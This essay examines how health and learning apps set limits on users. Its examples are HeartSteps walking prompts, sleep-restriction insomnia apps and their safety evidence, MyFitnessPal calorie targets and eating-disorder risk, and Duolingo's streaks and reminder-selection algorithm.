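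One prompt a day doesn't seem to have driven people away, since the control group had the highest rate of formal withdrawal. The group with the learning algorithm gained 296 more steps a day than the control group in the first month and 210 more in the second. Its lead over people who received random prompts shrank from 218 steps to 147, which was no longer statistically significant. In the exit survey, 78% of respondents in the learning group would recommend the prompts to friends or family starting to get fit, but so would 49% of those in the control group, who had never received any, which makes users' opinions harder to interpret.

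Basing the reward on feelings about exercise, as the HeartSteps team plans, would help the guilty walker if her guilt spoils walking for her. It would not account for the annoyance of someone who loves walking but can't stand the app. Designers could add a penalty for annoyance, but they would have to decide how many steps would offset a moment of irritation. Users would surely disagree, since many sign up for such an app because they want to be nagged.

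A simpler approach is to let users set a daily maximum, which can be zero and does not expire after 12 hours. The software can count prompts exactly, but it cannot measure irritation as precisely. HeartSteps already has a similar rule, a one-hour gap between notifications. If the maximum is a constraint and not a penalty, the software will not send a third prompt to someone who asked for two, however many extra steps it expects the prompt to produce.

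## A sleep app that restricts time in bed

HeartSteps sends fewer prompts when its users tire of them. An app that treats insomnia by sleep restriction instead tells people who already feel exhausted to stay up later, because the treatment works by making them sleepier at bedtime.

About one adult in ten has insomnia disorder, which means trouble falling or staying asleep at least three nights a week for three months or more, with effects on daily life. Some of them spend extra hours in bed to make up for lost sleep, and lie awake for longer. Sleep restriction therapy cuts their time in bed to roughly the time they sleep. Kyle (2024), reporting on a large English trial, explains that this builds pressure to sleep that can override the mental and bodily arousal keeping people awake, while regular hours strengthen the body clock.

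Restricting time in bed is usually one part of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a short course that clinical guidelines recommend as the first treatment. Few patients get this course. Sweetman, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of high-risk sleep apnea on treatment-response* that about 90% of Australian primary care patients with insomnia get sleeping pills, and 1% are referred to a psychologist for the course. An app could reach many more patients.

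### The weekly rule

The therapy relies on sleep efficiency, the time a person sleeps divided by the time they spend in bed. *Long-term follow-up of insomnia patients* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Good Sleep 365, an app used in Chinese sleep clinics, uses this ratio to schedule users' time in bed. The user keeps a sleep diary and gets up at the same time every day. The app sets the allowed time in bed to the user's average sleep, usually over the past week, but never below five hours, and counts back from the wake-up time to find the bedtime. Each week, it adds 15 minutes if efficiency is above 85%, removes 15 minutes if it is below 80%, and otherwise leaves the schedule unchanged.

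Suppose a man goes to bed at 11 p.m., gets up at 7 a.m. and sleeps five and a half of those eight hours, a sleep efficiency of 69%. His first three weeks might look like this.

| Week | Time in bed | Bedtime | Average sleep | Efficiency | Change for next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 h | 11:00 p.m. | 5 h 30 min | 69% | Cut to 5 h 30 min |
| 1 | 5 h 30 min | 1:30 a.m. | 5 h | 91% | Add 15 min |
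| 2 | 5 h 45 min | 1:15 a.m. | 4 h 45 min | 83% | None |
| 3 | 5 h 45 min | 1:15 a.m. | 5 h 5 min | 88% | Add 15 min |

His sleep efficiency rises by 22 points in the first week, although he sleeps half an hour less. Efficiency is a proxy for good sleep, and it can improve while he gets more tired. Reaching seven hours in bed would take six increases, or six weeks if every week goes well.

The thresholds are conventions, and they vary. *Diagnosis and treatment of chronic insomnia* (Saddichha, 2010) describes a version that leaves the schedule unchanged when sleep efficiency is between 80% and 90%, so the man would not have received his second increase. In *Physiological Markers of Arousal Change with Psychological Treatment for Insomnia* (Miller, Kyle and colleagues, 2015), the therapist cut time in bed whenever efficiency fell below 85%. Under that rule, he would have lost 15 minutes in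 bed after his second week, when he was already sleeping less than five hours a night.

The diary is another source of error. The eight patients who completed the treatment in Miller's study reported sleeping about 336 minutes a night beforehand, while wrist sensors recorded an average of 422. The sensors may have overestimated sleep, since they can record lying still as sleeping. But if people with insomnia sleep more than they think, a schedule based on their diaries cuts real sleep as well as time awake. The sensors recorded 86 minutes less sleep a night in the first week of treatment than before it, and 53 minutes less in the fifth.

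### How Sleepcare negotiated

In *Mobile Phone-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia* (2017), Horsch, Lancee and colleagues tested Sleepcare, a Dutch app that delivered the treatment without a therapist. The program lasted six to seven weeks and included a sleep diary, a relaxation exercise and advice on sleep habits. Sleep restriction began after a week if the user had filled in at least six diary entries and had an average sleep efficiency below 85%.

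The app used the diary to calculate an ideal and a maximum time in bed. The maximum was always at least an hour less than the user's average time in bed. The advised time had to be at least five hours and fall between the user's average time asleep and average time in bed. The paper also defines the ideal as the average time in bed, but this can't be right, because it would make the ideal longer than the maximum. The ideal was probably close to the average time asleep, as in the standard therapy.

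The app suggested the ideal first. The user could accept it, negotiate a longer time up to the maximum, or refuse sleep restriction and continue with the rest of the program. The app would first have suggested about five and a half hours to the man in the example, and he could have negotiated up to seven. Every week, the app added 15 minutes if his efficiency was above 85%. If it was lower, the app suggested either the same schedule or 15 minutes less, depending on how well he had kept to the last one.

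The five-hour floor is a constraint that the app can easily enforce, because it proposes the hours itself. But the floor applies to time in bed, and a person who spends five hours in bed may sleep only four. Sleepcare therefore had a separate rule for users who averaged less than five hours of sleep. After five days, it warned them against activities such as driving while sleepy. In later warnings, it told them to see their doctor, and it stopped the restriction automatically. The man in the example would have received his first warning in week two. Under the rule that Huang and colleagues describe for Good Sleep 365, his short sleep made no difference as long as his time in bed stayed above the floor.

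### What the trial found

Horsch and colleagues randomly assigned 151 adults with relatively mild insomnia to the app (74 people) or a waiting list (77). On an insomnia questionnaire scored from 0 to 28, both groups started at an average of 16.4, and afterwards the app group averaged 9.9 and the waiting list 13.2. Sleep efficiency rose from 77.6% to 84.8% with the app and from 77.0% to 78.3% without it. The differences in insomnia score and sleep efficiency were moderate, at about 0.7 standard deviations each. Symptoms of depression and anxiety also fell more in the app group. App users mainly spent less of the night lying awake. Their total sleep rose by 28 minutes, compared with 15 for the waiting list, a difference that could be due to chance.

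Only 61% of the app group filled in the final questionnaires, compared with 81% of the waiting list, who had to fill them in before they could get the app. Among those who answered, 20 of 45 app users (44%) improved by at least eight points, which counts as clinically meaningful, compared with 7 of 62 people on the waiting list (11%). Assuming that none of the people who didn't answer improved, the figures become 27% and 9%, which still favors the app. Three months later, only 29 app users answered. Their average score had held steady, but the waiting list had received the app by then, so there was no comparison group.

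The comparison with a waiting list also makes the app look more effective than it is. People who know they are getting a treatment tend to report feeling better, and every outcome in the trial was self-reported.

Only 38 of the 74 people in the app group agreed to a restricted schedule. Of the other 36, two never downloaded the app, 13 filled in fewer than seven diary entries, and some may have slept too efficiently to qualify, so they did not all refuse. Of the 38 who agreed, 32 stayed in bed on most nights for longer than they had promised. Average time in bed in the app group fell from 506 minutes before the trial to 495 after it.

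So the trial tested a mild treatment that half the users never started, and it provides little evidence about how well or how safely a strict version works without a therapist. The researchers chose leniency because they assumed that a lenient restriction was better than none and that people who could bargain would be more likely to stay. They left open how an app should balance strictness against the user's autonomy.

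A little human contact may help more than strictness. *Smartphone application‐delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia with telephone support for insomnia disorder* (Jansson‐Fröjmark and Sunnhed, 2024) reports a Swedish trial in which 32 people were given an app with the same five-hour minimum time in bed and a weekly call of about 15 minutes from a psychologist. One person dropped out. The average insomnia score fell from 19.2 to 6.0, compared with a fall from 18.6 to 14.7 among people on a waiting list. No group used the app without calls, so the trial can't show how much the calls contributed. The people running it also had a stake in the result, since the company behind the app took part and Sunnhed was one of the two therapists.

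### Sleepier before they get better

Researchers in a sleep laboratory measured how four weeks of sleep restriction affected 16 patients. Brain recordings showed that they slept 91 minutes less than before treatment on the first night, 78 minutes less on the eighth and 69 minutes less on the 22nd. In a test of sustained attention, in which a person responds to a signal as fast as possible, they had more lapses at three of five checks during treatment and slower reactions at four. They also rated themselves sleepier in each of the first three weeks. Three months after the start, all of these measures were back to normal. The study had no comparison group, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of an hour and a half on the first night.

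Other patients report similar problems. In the Swedish trial, 25 of the 31 people who answered had at least one unwanted effect. Of these, 23 had fatigue, and eight said an unwanted effect had interfered with the treatment. *Efficacy of a behavioral self-help treatment with or without therapist guidance* (2012) found that nine participants thought sleep restriction made them more tired or was too demanding. One person left that trial because the restriction had increased their pain.

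Che, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of the correlation between the degree of sleepiness and the therapeutic effect*, tracked sleepiness in 2,271 patients who used Good Sleep 365. It peaked in the second week, returned to its starting level by week 12, and was below that level by week 16. Of the 1,333 patients with full data for week two, 625 (47%) had become sleepier. By week 16, these patients' scores for poor sleep had dropped by 40%, compared with 30% for the rest. Che and colleagues conclude that the early sleepiness is a sign of adaptation, not an adverse effect.

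That claim goes too far. Patients who stick to the schedule tend to be both sleepier in week two and better off in week 16, so their sleepiness may only be a sign that they followed it. About 930 of the 2,271 patients had no assessment in week two, and anyone who gave up because they couldn't stay awake at work would be among them. Sleepiness that predicts recovery can also still cause a crash in the meantime. It is a harm that the patient accepts in exchange for a benefit, like the planned drop in an athlete's performance during a training camp.

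Some evidence points the other way. In *Heterogeneous daily vigilance responses during supervised in‐lab CBT‐I in insomnia* (2026), Zhang and Khatami looked back at 56 patients who had spent two weeks in a Swiss clinic on five to six hours in bed a night. Neither their sleepiness nor their reaction times changed systematically over ten working days. Zhang and Khatami suggest that poor supervision at home may explain the earlier findings. But if patients had slowed down on the first day and stayed slow, the data would also show no change. Patients also reacted more slowly when they felt sleepier, which is useful because an app can ask users how sleepy they feel.

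The best evidence on accidents comes from the English trial. In *Nurse-delivered sleep restriction therapy to improve insomnia disorder in primary care*, Kyle, Bower and colleagues report that 642 adults got either a leaflet on sleep habits or the leaflet plus four weeks of sleep restriction with a nurse. After six months the restriction group had milder insomnia, averaging 10.9 on the insomnia scale against 13.9 for the others, and the benefit lasted for a year. The groups did not differ in falls, driving accidents, near misses, sleepiness at the wheel or accidents at work. Each group had eight serious adverse events, and the trial team attributed none of them to the treatment.

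This is reassuring about patients whom a nurse sees or phones every week. It does not rule out a small increase in crashes, because crashes are rare and each group had only 321 people. Participants reported these events at three, six and twelve months, so they also had to remember a tired month from some time earlier.

An automated program is even less likely to find out. The trial protocol *Digital Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Insomnia versus sleep hygiene education* (2016) says the team would probably not learn of every serious event, because the trial ran entirely online.

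### Sleep apnoea

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the throat repeatedly closes during sleep, and the sleeper keeps waking to breathe. Sweetman and colleagues estimate that 30% to 40% of people with insomnia also have it, and most people with apnoea don't know they have it.

Apnoea and insomnia can look alike in a sleep diary because the diary doesn't record why someone wakes. Suppose a woman's breathing wakes her so often that she sleeps 78% of her time in bed every week. The weekly rule cuts her time in bed by 15 minutes each time until it reaches five hours, then keeps it there. The shorter nights don't treat her apnoea, and she may have been dangerously sleepy before she started.

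Sweetman and colleagues built a program for such users, Bedtime Window, which asks about sleepiness at each weekly session and can relax the restriction or extend the time in bed in response. They tried it on 62 adults, 19 of whom probably had undiagnosed apnoea, based on a short questionnaire about snoring, weight, age and pauses in breathing. Sleepiness did not rise significantly at any session, either in people with suspected apnoea or in the others. Those with suspected apnoea did at least as well as the rest. After 16 weeks, insomnia had cleared up in 8 of the 13 who answered in that group, compared with 9 of 35 in the other.

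Nineteen people is a very small group, and the trial had already excluded those most at risk: anyone who was very sleepy at the start, drove for a living, worked shifts or had ever had a crash caused by sleepiness. Nobody confirmed the suspected apnoea with an overnight sleep study, the standard test. The program relies on a questionnaire because sleep studies are expensive and often have long waiting lists.

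Snoring, the most obvious warning sign, may be of little use by itself. Che and colleagues report a weak correlation between snoring and becoming sleepier in week two, but 40% of the patients who became sleepier snored, compared with 38% of the others. The researchers had also excluded everyone with diagnosed apnoea.

### When the push is defensible

Sleep restriction harms people a little for a few weeks so that they sleep better for months, and the English trial shows that this can be worthwhile. Whether an app may offer it depends on what the user knows beforehand and what happens if it goes badly.

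Users need to know before they consent that they will be sleepier at first. A user who expects steady improvement will take the sleepiness of week two as failure, or won't think to leave the car at home. Sleepcare showed its driving warning only after five days, and only to people averaging less than five hours of sleep. The laboratory patients lost an hour and a half of sleep on the first night, so the warning should come before the first late bedtime. Agreeing in advance to be tired is also a kind of precommitment, which gives the app some reason to hold a user to his later bedtime when he wants to go to bed at midnight.

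Sleepcare users could refuse the restriction, and most of those who accepted it went to bed early or got up late, with no penalty beyond the next weekly review. Half the group missed out on what was supposed to be the most effective part of the program. But a user may be the only one who knows they are too tired to cope, and a refusal is then the best safety signal the app will get. Good Sleep 365 gives users less freedom because they cannot skip a module to reach the next one, although a patient can negotiate the bedtime with a doctor at the clinic.

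The restriction also needs an end. Nurses in the English trial stopped it after four weeks, and Sleepcare after six or seven. The weekly calculation doesn't set an end, so a user who never reaches the threshold never gets the time back, as the case of the woman with apnoea shows. The evidence that sleepiness fades by the third month comes from courses that ended, but a subscription app has no set end date.

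Most of these protections would be simple for a consumer company to program, including the floor, the end date, the refusal button and a weekly question about sleepiness. Screening is harder. Horsch and colleagues excluded 269 of the 639 people who started their questionnaire, for reasons that included possible apnoea, shift work, pregnancy and depression. The English trial also excluded people with epilepsy or bipolar disorder, because sleep restriction may be unsafe for them. An app-store version with no screening questions would accept all of these people, and the trials don't show how they would fare. Even with screening, a van driver who badly wants to sleep could give a false answer.

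Trial participants also had someone to turn to. *The Sleep Or Mood Novel Adjunctive therapy (SOMNA) trial* (2015) tested SHUTi, another automated program that never restricts users to less than five hours in bed. Its protocol lists tiredness as the only safety concern, and the trial had no independent safety committee, partly because every participant was under a psychiatrist's care. Someone who downloads a similar program may not have told a doctor about their insomnia.

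A consumer app might also replace the diary with a watch, which spares the user a daily chore but introduces errors the user can't see. For someone who spends 5 hours 45 minutes in bed, a 20-minute error in estimated sleep shifts efficiency by almost six percentage points. Under the Good Sleep 365 rule, the threshold for adding time in bed is only five points above the threshold for cutting it.

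## Calorie targets and eating disorders

The man with insomnia wants to sleep, and nobody would question that goal, whatever they think of his 1:30 a.m. bedtime. But a goal that someone gives an app may be part of an illness. People with eating disorders such as anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa may starve themselves, exercise compulsively or vomit to make up for eating, and some want to lose weight that they can't safely lose. If such a person asks a calorie-counting app to help her lose weight, a more effective app may do her more harm.

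### From a weekly rate to a daily budget

MyFitnessPal combines a food diary with a daily calorie budget. It has 180 million users, according to *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies*. A new user enters her age, height, weight, sex and usual activity, and the app estimates how many calories would keep her weight steady. She then chooses how much she wants to lose each week, and the app subtracts calories to match. She also enters a goal weight, but MyFitnessPal explains that this only changes how many pounds the app shows she has left to lose.

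The Mifflin-St Jeor equation is a common way to estimate calorie needs, though MyFitnessPal's exact formula may differ. For a healthy woman of 23 who is 165 cm tall and weighs 60 kg, the version given by NASM, which certifies fitness trainers, is 10 × 60 + 6.25 × 165 − 5 × 23 − 161, or about 1,355 calories a day at rest. Multiplying by 1.375, a usual factor for light activity, gives 1,863. Apps commonly count a pound of body weight as 3,500 calories, so losing a pound a week means eating 500 fewer calories a day.

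| Weekly loss she chooses | Calories subtracted per day | Result | Budget after the app's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,863 | 1,863 |
| Half a pound | 250 | 1,613 | 1,613 |
| One pound | 500 | 1,363 | 1,363 |
| Two pounds | 1,000 | 863 | 1,200 |

Suppose her goal weight would leave her underweight. Her calorie budget would be the same as with a healthy goal, because the calculation doesn't use goal weight. The help page doesn't mention a check for unhealthy goal weights, though the app may have one elsewhere. The formula lowers her budget by about 14 calories for each kilogram she loses. Her steady weight loss would look like success, just as the runner's data looked excellent while the shinbone was failing.

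More accurate software would not solve this problem. MacroFactor's *What should I do if my initial expenditure or recommended energy intake* describes an app that updates its program every week and, after three or four weeks, bases its recommendations on the user's own weight and food records. A better estimate would make it easier for this woman to reach the dangerous weight.

Some programs do set calorie targets from an amount of weight to lose and a date. Real Appeal's *Calorie Goal Support* describes a default goal of losing 5% of body weight within 26 weeks, which for a 60 kg woman means eating about 130 fewer calories a day. If she could choose to lose the same 3 kg in four weeks, she would have to cut over 800 calories a day.

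### The minimum and the warning

MyFitnessPal does not calculate goals below 1,200 calories a day for women or 1,500 for men. The company attributes these figures to the US National Institutes of Health and says the minimum used to be 1,200 for both sexes. Users with advice from a doctor or dietitian can set their own goals, but the company does not describe any check that they have received it. The minimum therefore limits only the goals the app calculates, and users can still enter a different one.

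According to MyFitnessPal's *Completing Your Diary*, a woman who has logged at least 1,200 calories and marks her day as complete sees a projection of her weight in five weeks. If she has logged too little, she may see a warning. In 2014, a user copied the warning they had received into the forum thread *Starvation mode message*. It included the words "you are likely not eating enough". A message from the company, posted in reply to Shampwy in *What am I doing wrong*, says that it stopped showing the projection on low-calorie days largely to discourage people with eating disorders from abusing the app.

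These thresholds are based on the food logged, without subtracting exercise. In the forum thread *Program yelling at me for eating too little*, a user points out that someone who ate 1,200 calories and burned 800 would still get a projection, which the user calls absurd. But the daily budget does count exercise, and MyFitnessPal tells users that they "earn more calories to eat by exercising". This is sensible for most people, since someone who runs for an hour needs more food. But someone who already feels that she must earn every meal by exercising sees the same idea in the app's daily calculation.

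The warning also goes to people who are eating enough. Shampwy, a new user, got it while logging about 1,000 calories a day and suspected that some food had gone unlogged. The software's record is the same whether a user skips dinner or forgets to log it.

### Elisa

Jacobs imagines Elisa, a woman in her early twenties who uses MyFitnessPal and has exercise bulimia, a compulsion to burn off calories that damages her health. Elisa judges herself largely by what others think of her and believes she has to look a certain way to be accepted. The app gives her badges for reaching goals and lets her compare herself with other users, which can be especially harmful because people with eating disorders often compete over their disorders. Jacobs quotes a person with an eating disorder who found that seeing the length of a fast on an app motivated them to keep fasting. MyFitnessPal's current App Store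 page advertises a fasting tracker.

Jacobs uses this case to ask what it means to call a user vulnerable. Some bioethicists say that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone can be hurt, but this doesn't tell a designer whom to protect or how. Others reserve the word for particular groups, which can lead to stereotyping and unjustified paternalism towards their members. Jacobs prefers a taxonomy by the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, which identifies the harm a person is at risk of, its source and the safeguard needed.

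The source of a vulnerability may be inherent, such as the body's needs or a person's emotional nature, or situational, such as poverty or social pressure. Elisa's belief that she must meet a beauty ideal is situational, and it makes her susceptible to exercise bulimia, an inherent vulnerability that is already harming her. A vulnerability can also be pathogenic, meaning that an attempt to help caused it or made it worse. Jacobs's example is Miriam, who is 88 and has a smart pill bottle that reminds her to take her medicine. The bottle can also send a record to her family, who might use it to argue that she should move to a nursing home. Miriam depends on them, so she may not feel able to refuse.

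Jacobs has two concerns about such technology, one about users' interests and the other about their autonomy. On interests, Jacobs argues that MyFitnessPal's designers had in mind a person with a healthy relationship with food. An influential 1999 article includes the rule that designers should never do to users what they would not want done to themselves, but a designer who enjoys collecting badges would follow this rule and still harm Elisa. Jacobs wants designers to involve the people who will use the product, but admits that there are few good methods for finding out what vulnerable people need.

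On autonomy, Jacobs proposes consent screens that explain one aspect of the app at a time and offer "yes", "no" and "more info". Elisa could read every screen and truthfully answer yes. Jacobs also requires persuasion to serve the user's interests, but later omits this condition and requires only that the user want the behaviour the app promotes. Elisa wants that behaviour, so only the condition about interests rules the app out. Being able to withdraw easily wouldn't protect her either, because she doesn't want to withdraw.

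### What patients report

Elisa is invented, but many people with eating disorders do use the app. Levinson, Fewell and Brosof surveyed 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder for *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (2017). About 75% had used MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. A systematic review by Moody, Ross and colleagues, *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (2025), gives a higher figure for the same study. It reports that 83% of 78 users said the app contributed at least somewhat, and 30% said it contributed very much.

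Only patients can report whether a number on the screen made them skip dinner, but they can't know whether they would have become ill without the app. People who are preoccupied with calories are more likely to install a calorie counter, so many patients would have used one even if it were harmless. Everyone in the study was ill, so it has no data on people who counted calories and stayed well. Patients who blamed the app more also tended to have worse symptoms, though the correlations were modest. The app may have worsened their symptoms, or sicker people may have used it more intensely.

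Interviews suggest how the app could do harm. In Eikey (2021), *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, 24 women described how the apps' focus on numbers, encouragement of frequent use and some kinds of feedback triggered or worsened their symptoms.

Surveys of the general population show the same pattern. Moody and colleagues found 27 studies of fitness and diet trackers, most of them one-off surveys. Seven of the eight surveys that measured overall disordered eating found more of it among users. In one survey of 1,357 people, those who had ever used a calorie-tracking app scored almost a standard deviation higher on disordered eating than those who had not. How long people had used an app explained only about 3% of the variation in scores. Their reasons for using one mattered more, since those who tracked for weight or shape scored much higher than those who tracked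 for health.

### Whom the trials left out

An experiment can separate an app's effects from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. In *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App* (2021), Hahn, Kaciroti and colleagues randomly assigned women at the University of Michigan to use MyFitnessPal for a month or not to use it. Afterwards, the groups did not differ in disordered eating, fasting, binge eating or compulsive exercise. Moody and colleagues judged this study the only controlled experiment in their review with enough participants to detect a difference.

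The trial could not have included Elisa. It excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, scored high on a questionnaire about eating disorder risk, or tracked her diet in the past year, according to *Social media use and weight bias internalization* (Moufawad, Hoque and colleagues, 2024), which used data from the same 200 women. The researchers had good reason not to give calorie counters to women at high risk, but the result only shows that a month of tracking is probably safe for the average low-risk student.

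Even among low-risk women, the trial could have missed a rare harm. If tracking set off a disorder in one woman in 100, about one case would have appeared among the hundred or so who got the app, too few to tell from chance. Among 180 million users, the same rate would mean 1.8 million cases.

The other experiments leave similar gaps. A year-long trial in New Zealand of 250 adults in a weight-loss programme found no effect on disordered eating, but the participants had an average age of 44 and an average body mass index of 33, and many dropped out or didn't use the app as asked. In a 2024 study without a control group, 68 college women used MyFitnessPal for eight weeks. When they tracked more at one point in the day, they reported more restraint about food at the next, but not on the following day. Diet apps are supposed to increase restraint, so this finding alone doesn't show harm.

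Longer studies give some reason for concern. Among 1,446 young Americans, those who used diet or fitness apps in adolescence had more disordered eating eight years later. In a smaller follow-up of 138 of them, the type of app made no difference, but using one to manage weight was associated with an increase in disordered eating. The surveys and this follow-up suggest that asking why a person wants to count calories could give an app useful information.

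Tracking can also be part of treatment. Moody and colleagues note that some therapies for eating disorders include food diaries. *Telemedicine in Eating Disorder Treatment*, a 2025 review, describes a randomized trial in which a monitoring app reduced binge eating and purging. That app was built for patients with bulimia or binge eating disorder. A commercial tracker gives instant feedback, rewards and comparisons with strangers, and only the user reads the diary.

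### Complaints on social media

In *Living well*, a paper in the *British Journal of Health Psychology*, Sheen, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied users whom researchers seldom reach. They collected 58,881 posts on X about five fitness apps and kept the 13,799 that software classed as negative, more than half of them about MyFitnessPal. Another program sorted these into ten topics and picked out 20 typical posts for each. The researchers based their themes on six topics, so the findings come from a close reading of about 120 posts.

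Those posts describe shame about logging a takeaway, irritation at reminders, and giving up after a bad day. They can't show how common such feelings are, because the researchers set out to collect complaints and many of the posts were jokes. One user wrote that MyFitnessPal had set a goal of minus 700 calories a day. That conflicts with the company's stated minimum, so it may have been a glitch, a misreading or a joke. Sheen and colleagues say that calorie targets are determined by users' weight goals and could therefore be unsafe. MyFitnessPal says it bases the target on the weekly rate of weight loss the user chooses, and doesn't set it below the minimum.

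The shame can mislead any app that tries to spot eating disorders. People who are ashamed of a meal may leave it out of the diary, which makes their records look like those of someone who is starving.

### What an app can do about a suspected disorder

An app could screen its users for eating disorders with a questionnaire. *Eating Disorder Risk and Its Biobehavioural Correlates in Italian University Students*, a 2026 survey of 2,691 students, found that 34.6% screened positive on a standard five-question one. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 students actually had an eating disorder. Even if the questionnaire caught all 50, it would also flag 296 others, so about 86% of the people flagged would not have one. The right response to a positive result therefore depends on how much that response would burden someone who is well.

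A low-calorie warning is a small burden the first time for a user it isn't meant for, but the burden grows with repetition. In the forum thread *Low Calorie Count Warning*, a user who had stopped overeating and switched to lighter food kept getting messages about "starvation mode". The warnings may not help the people they are meant for either. Moody and colleagues report that people commonly find ways around such measures, citing McCaig, Elliott and colleagues' study of online forum comments, *Engagement with MyFitnessPal in eating disorders*. Eikey found that the warnings motivated some people to eat even less.

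The app could refuse the target. MyFitnessPal already does this with its minimum, but that can make weight loss very slow for small, older people. By the same formula, a sedentary woman of 70 who is 150 cm tall and weighs 60 kg burns about 1,230 calories a day. On a budget of 1,200 she would lose a pound roughly every three and a half months, though she is slightly overweight and might benefit from losing some weight. Refusing an underweight goal weight would affect users without an eating disorder much less, since few of them have a good reason to want one, and the app would not have to guess about anyone's mental health. This is a form of soft paternalism, which means interfering when a choice may not be fully the person's own. But it would miss anyone who has an eating disorder at a normal weight, and a determined user can enter a false height or move to another app.

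Hiding calorie numbers addresses the fixation that Eikey's participants described. Korpusik, YazdanSepas and Almstedt (2026), in *A Smartphone App to Improve Intuitive Eating and Diet Quality*, built an app that encourages people to eat according to hunger and fullness instead of counting calories. They tested it with 45 students for four weeks, too few people and too short a time to show whether it prevents eating disorders. For a user without an eating disorder who is trying to lose weight, the numbers are the reason to use the app. Patel, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Self-Monitoring Strategies for Weight Loss in a Smartphone App*, call tracking food a valuable part of weight-loss treatment, but note that people soon stop doing it. Hiding calories makes more sense as a setting that a user or their therapist can turn on than as something the app imposes.

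A referral to care can briefly alarm or offend a user who is well, though less so if the app shows everyone who asks for rapid weight loss where to get help. Contacting a doctor or relative without permission is much more serious. Elisa could lose control over who knows about her illness, as Miriam might over who knows about her pills, and a person who fears exposure may stop recording honestly or never seek help.

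The app can also leave the user's diary alone but stop encouraging her. It could drop the badges, comparisons, weight projection and credit for exercise, and send fewer reminders. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, a 2025 analysis of a 12-month trial, found that self-monitoring of weight did not contribute to disordered eating, and stressed that reminders should be few and unobtrusive. That result may not apply to counting every meal. Still, a user without a disorder would lose only some motivation, so this is a reasonable response even to weak evidence of one.

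MyFitnessPal now has an AI coach that can draw on a user's goals and history, and the app supports people taking GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite. A woman on one of these drugs and a woman with anorexia could log the same very low calorie intake. The coach could ask about medication and why she wants to lose weight, which might spare the first woman a needless warning. The woman with anorexia may not answer truthfully, so the app should stop encouraging her to lose weight whatever she says.

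## Streaks and reminders in language learning

Language practice carries little physical risk, so the limits that matter in a language app are mostly refusals, when a learner has had enough for the day, and sometimes psychological limits, when practice she used to enjoy starts to make her anxious. Duolingo is the best-known app of this kind, with 64.9 million daily users according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). It is free with advertisements, which subscribers pay to remove.

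### The streak and the freeze

A streak is the number of days in a row on which a learner has completed a lesson, whether they studied for five minutes or an hour. Duolingo explains on its blog that a streak motivates people differently as it grows. A third day makes a two-day streak 50% longer, which feels like progress. Day 201 adds only 0.5%, so by then the company relies on loss aversion, the tendency to be especially unwilling to lose something one already has. A learner who doesn't feel like studying does a lesson anyway to keep the 200-day streak.

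If a Duolingo learner misses a day, her streak goes back to zero unless she has a Streak Freeze, which pauses it for one day. She can hold up to two, and she buys them with gems, the app's own currency. Duolingo cites a study from the University of Pennsylvania and UCLA, in which people with a little slack in their goals were more motivated than people with rigid rules. The company then got a similar result in its own app when it let learners hold two freezes at once. The number of people practising on a given day rose by 0.38%, even though they could now skip more days without losing their streaks.

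That test, like most of Duolingo's published tests, measured how many people used the app. A new animation for extending a streak made beginners 1.7% more likely to be using the app a week later. The company also says that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course, but this is much weaker evidence, because determined people are more likely both to keep a streak and to finish a course.

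### Choosing which reminder to send

Duolingo also sends practice reminders from a pool of messages that its staff have written. It used to pick them at random. In 2020 two of its researchers, Yancey and Settles, published a bandit algorithm, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, that learns which messages work. The reward is a completed lesson, and the data that Duolingo released with the paper show whether the user completed one within two hours of the reminder.

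Duolingo's plain-language account from 2020 describes how its engineers compared reminder messages. They had about 200 million past reminders to learn from, but many learners do a lesson whatever message they get, so a message that goes mainly to them looks better than it is. The engineers therefore compared each message only with others that went to the same kind of learner. In an invented example, 60% of people with long streaks do a lesson after message A, but 62% of similar people do one after other messages. Message B goes to people who have stopped doing lessons, and 6% of them come back, against 4% after other messages. A's raw percentage is ten times B's, but A does slightly worse than other messages sent to similar learners, while B does better.

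Messages also become less effective with repetition, as the HeartSteps prompts did. An ordinary bandit would find the best message and send it every day. Duolingo's version lowers the score of any message the learner has seen recently, by an amount that shrinks over time. HeartSteps handles repetition by sending fewer prompts, while Duolingo's bandit changes the wording. As the company describes it, the software chooses which message to send and cannot choose to send none.

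IEEE Spectrum's *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, written in 2023 by three people who built the system, explains that the app times its reminders for when a user is most likely to practise and words them according to what has worked on that user before. The newsletter Growth Dives reports that its writer first opened the app at 9:36 p.m. and then got reminders at 9:06 every night. One on the third day read "I'm afraid of people who skip their lessons". Deconstructor of Fun, an industry analysis, reproduces a message from one of the app's cartoon characters saying "it would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak". The analysis admires these characters because their messages feel like they come from someone the user knows.

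In a 2020 post, Duolingo acknowledged that most people have swiped away a reminder and "probably felt a bit guilty". The software receives the same reward whether a user does a lesson out of guilt or cheerfully, so if guilt gets users to do more lessons, the software will learn to use it.

### A trial with 60,000 pupils

Duolingo's own tests can't show whether streaks help people learn. The best evidence on that comes from a mathematics platform in Peru. *Streaks to success* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2025) studied 60,000 pupils in grades four to six who had used the platform during the previous school year. For six weeks of the 2022 summer break, the platform offered them 30 exercises a week, which no teacher required.

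The researchers randomly assigned 24,000 pupils to get no messages during those weeks and 12,000 to each of three other groups. One group got a generic reminder every Monday. The second got the Monday reminder and a personal message on Thursday, which either encouraged them to finish the week's exercises or congratulated them on finishing them. The third got the Monday reminder and a Thursday message about their streak, counted in weeks, which urged them to extend it or start a new one.

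| Group | Used the platform at least once | Average weeks of use among those pupils (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.3% | 1.9 |
| Generic reminder | 6.7% | 2.1 |
| Personal message | 9.1% | 2.3 |
| Streak message | 8.1% | 2.5 |
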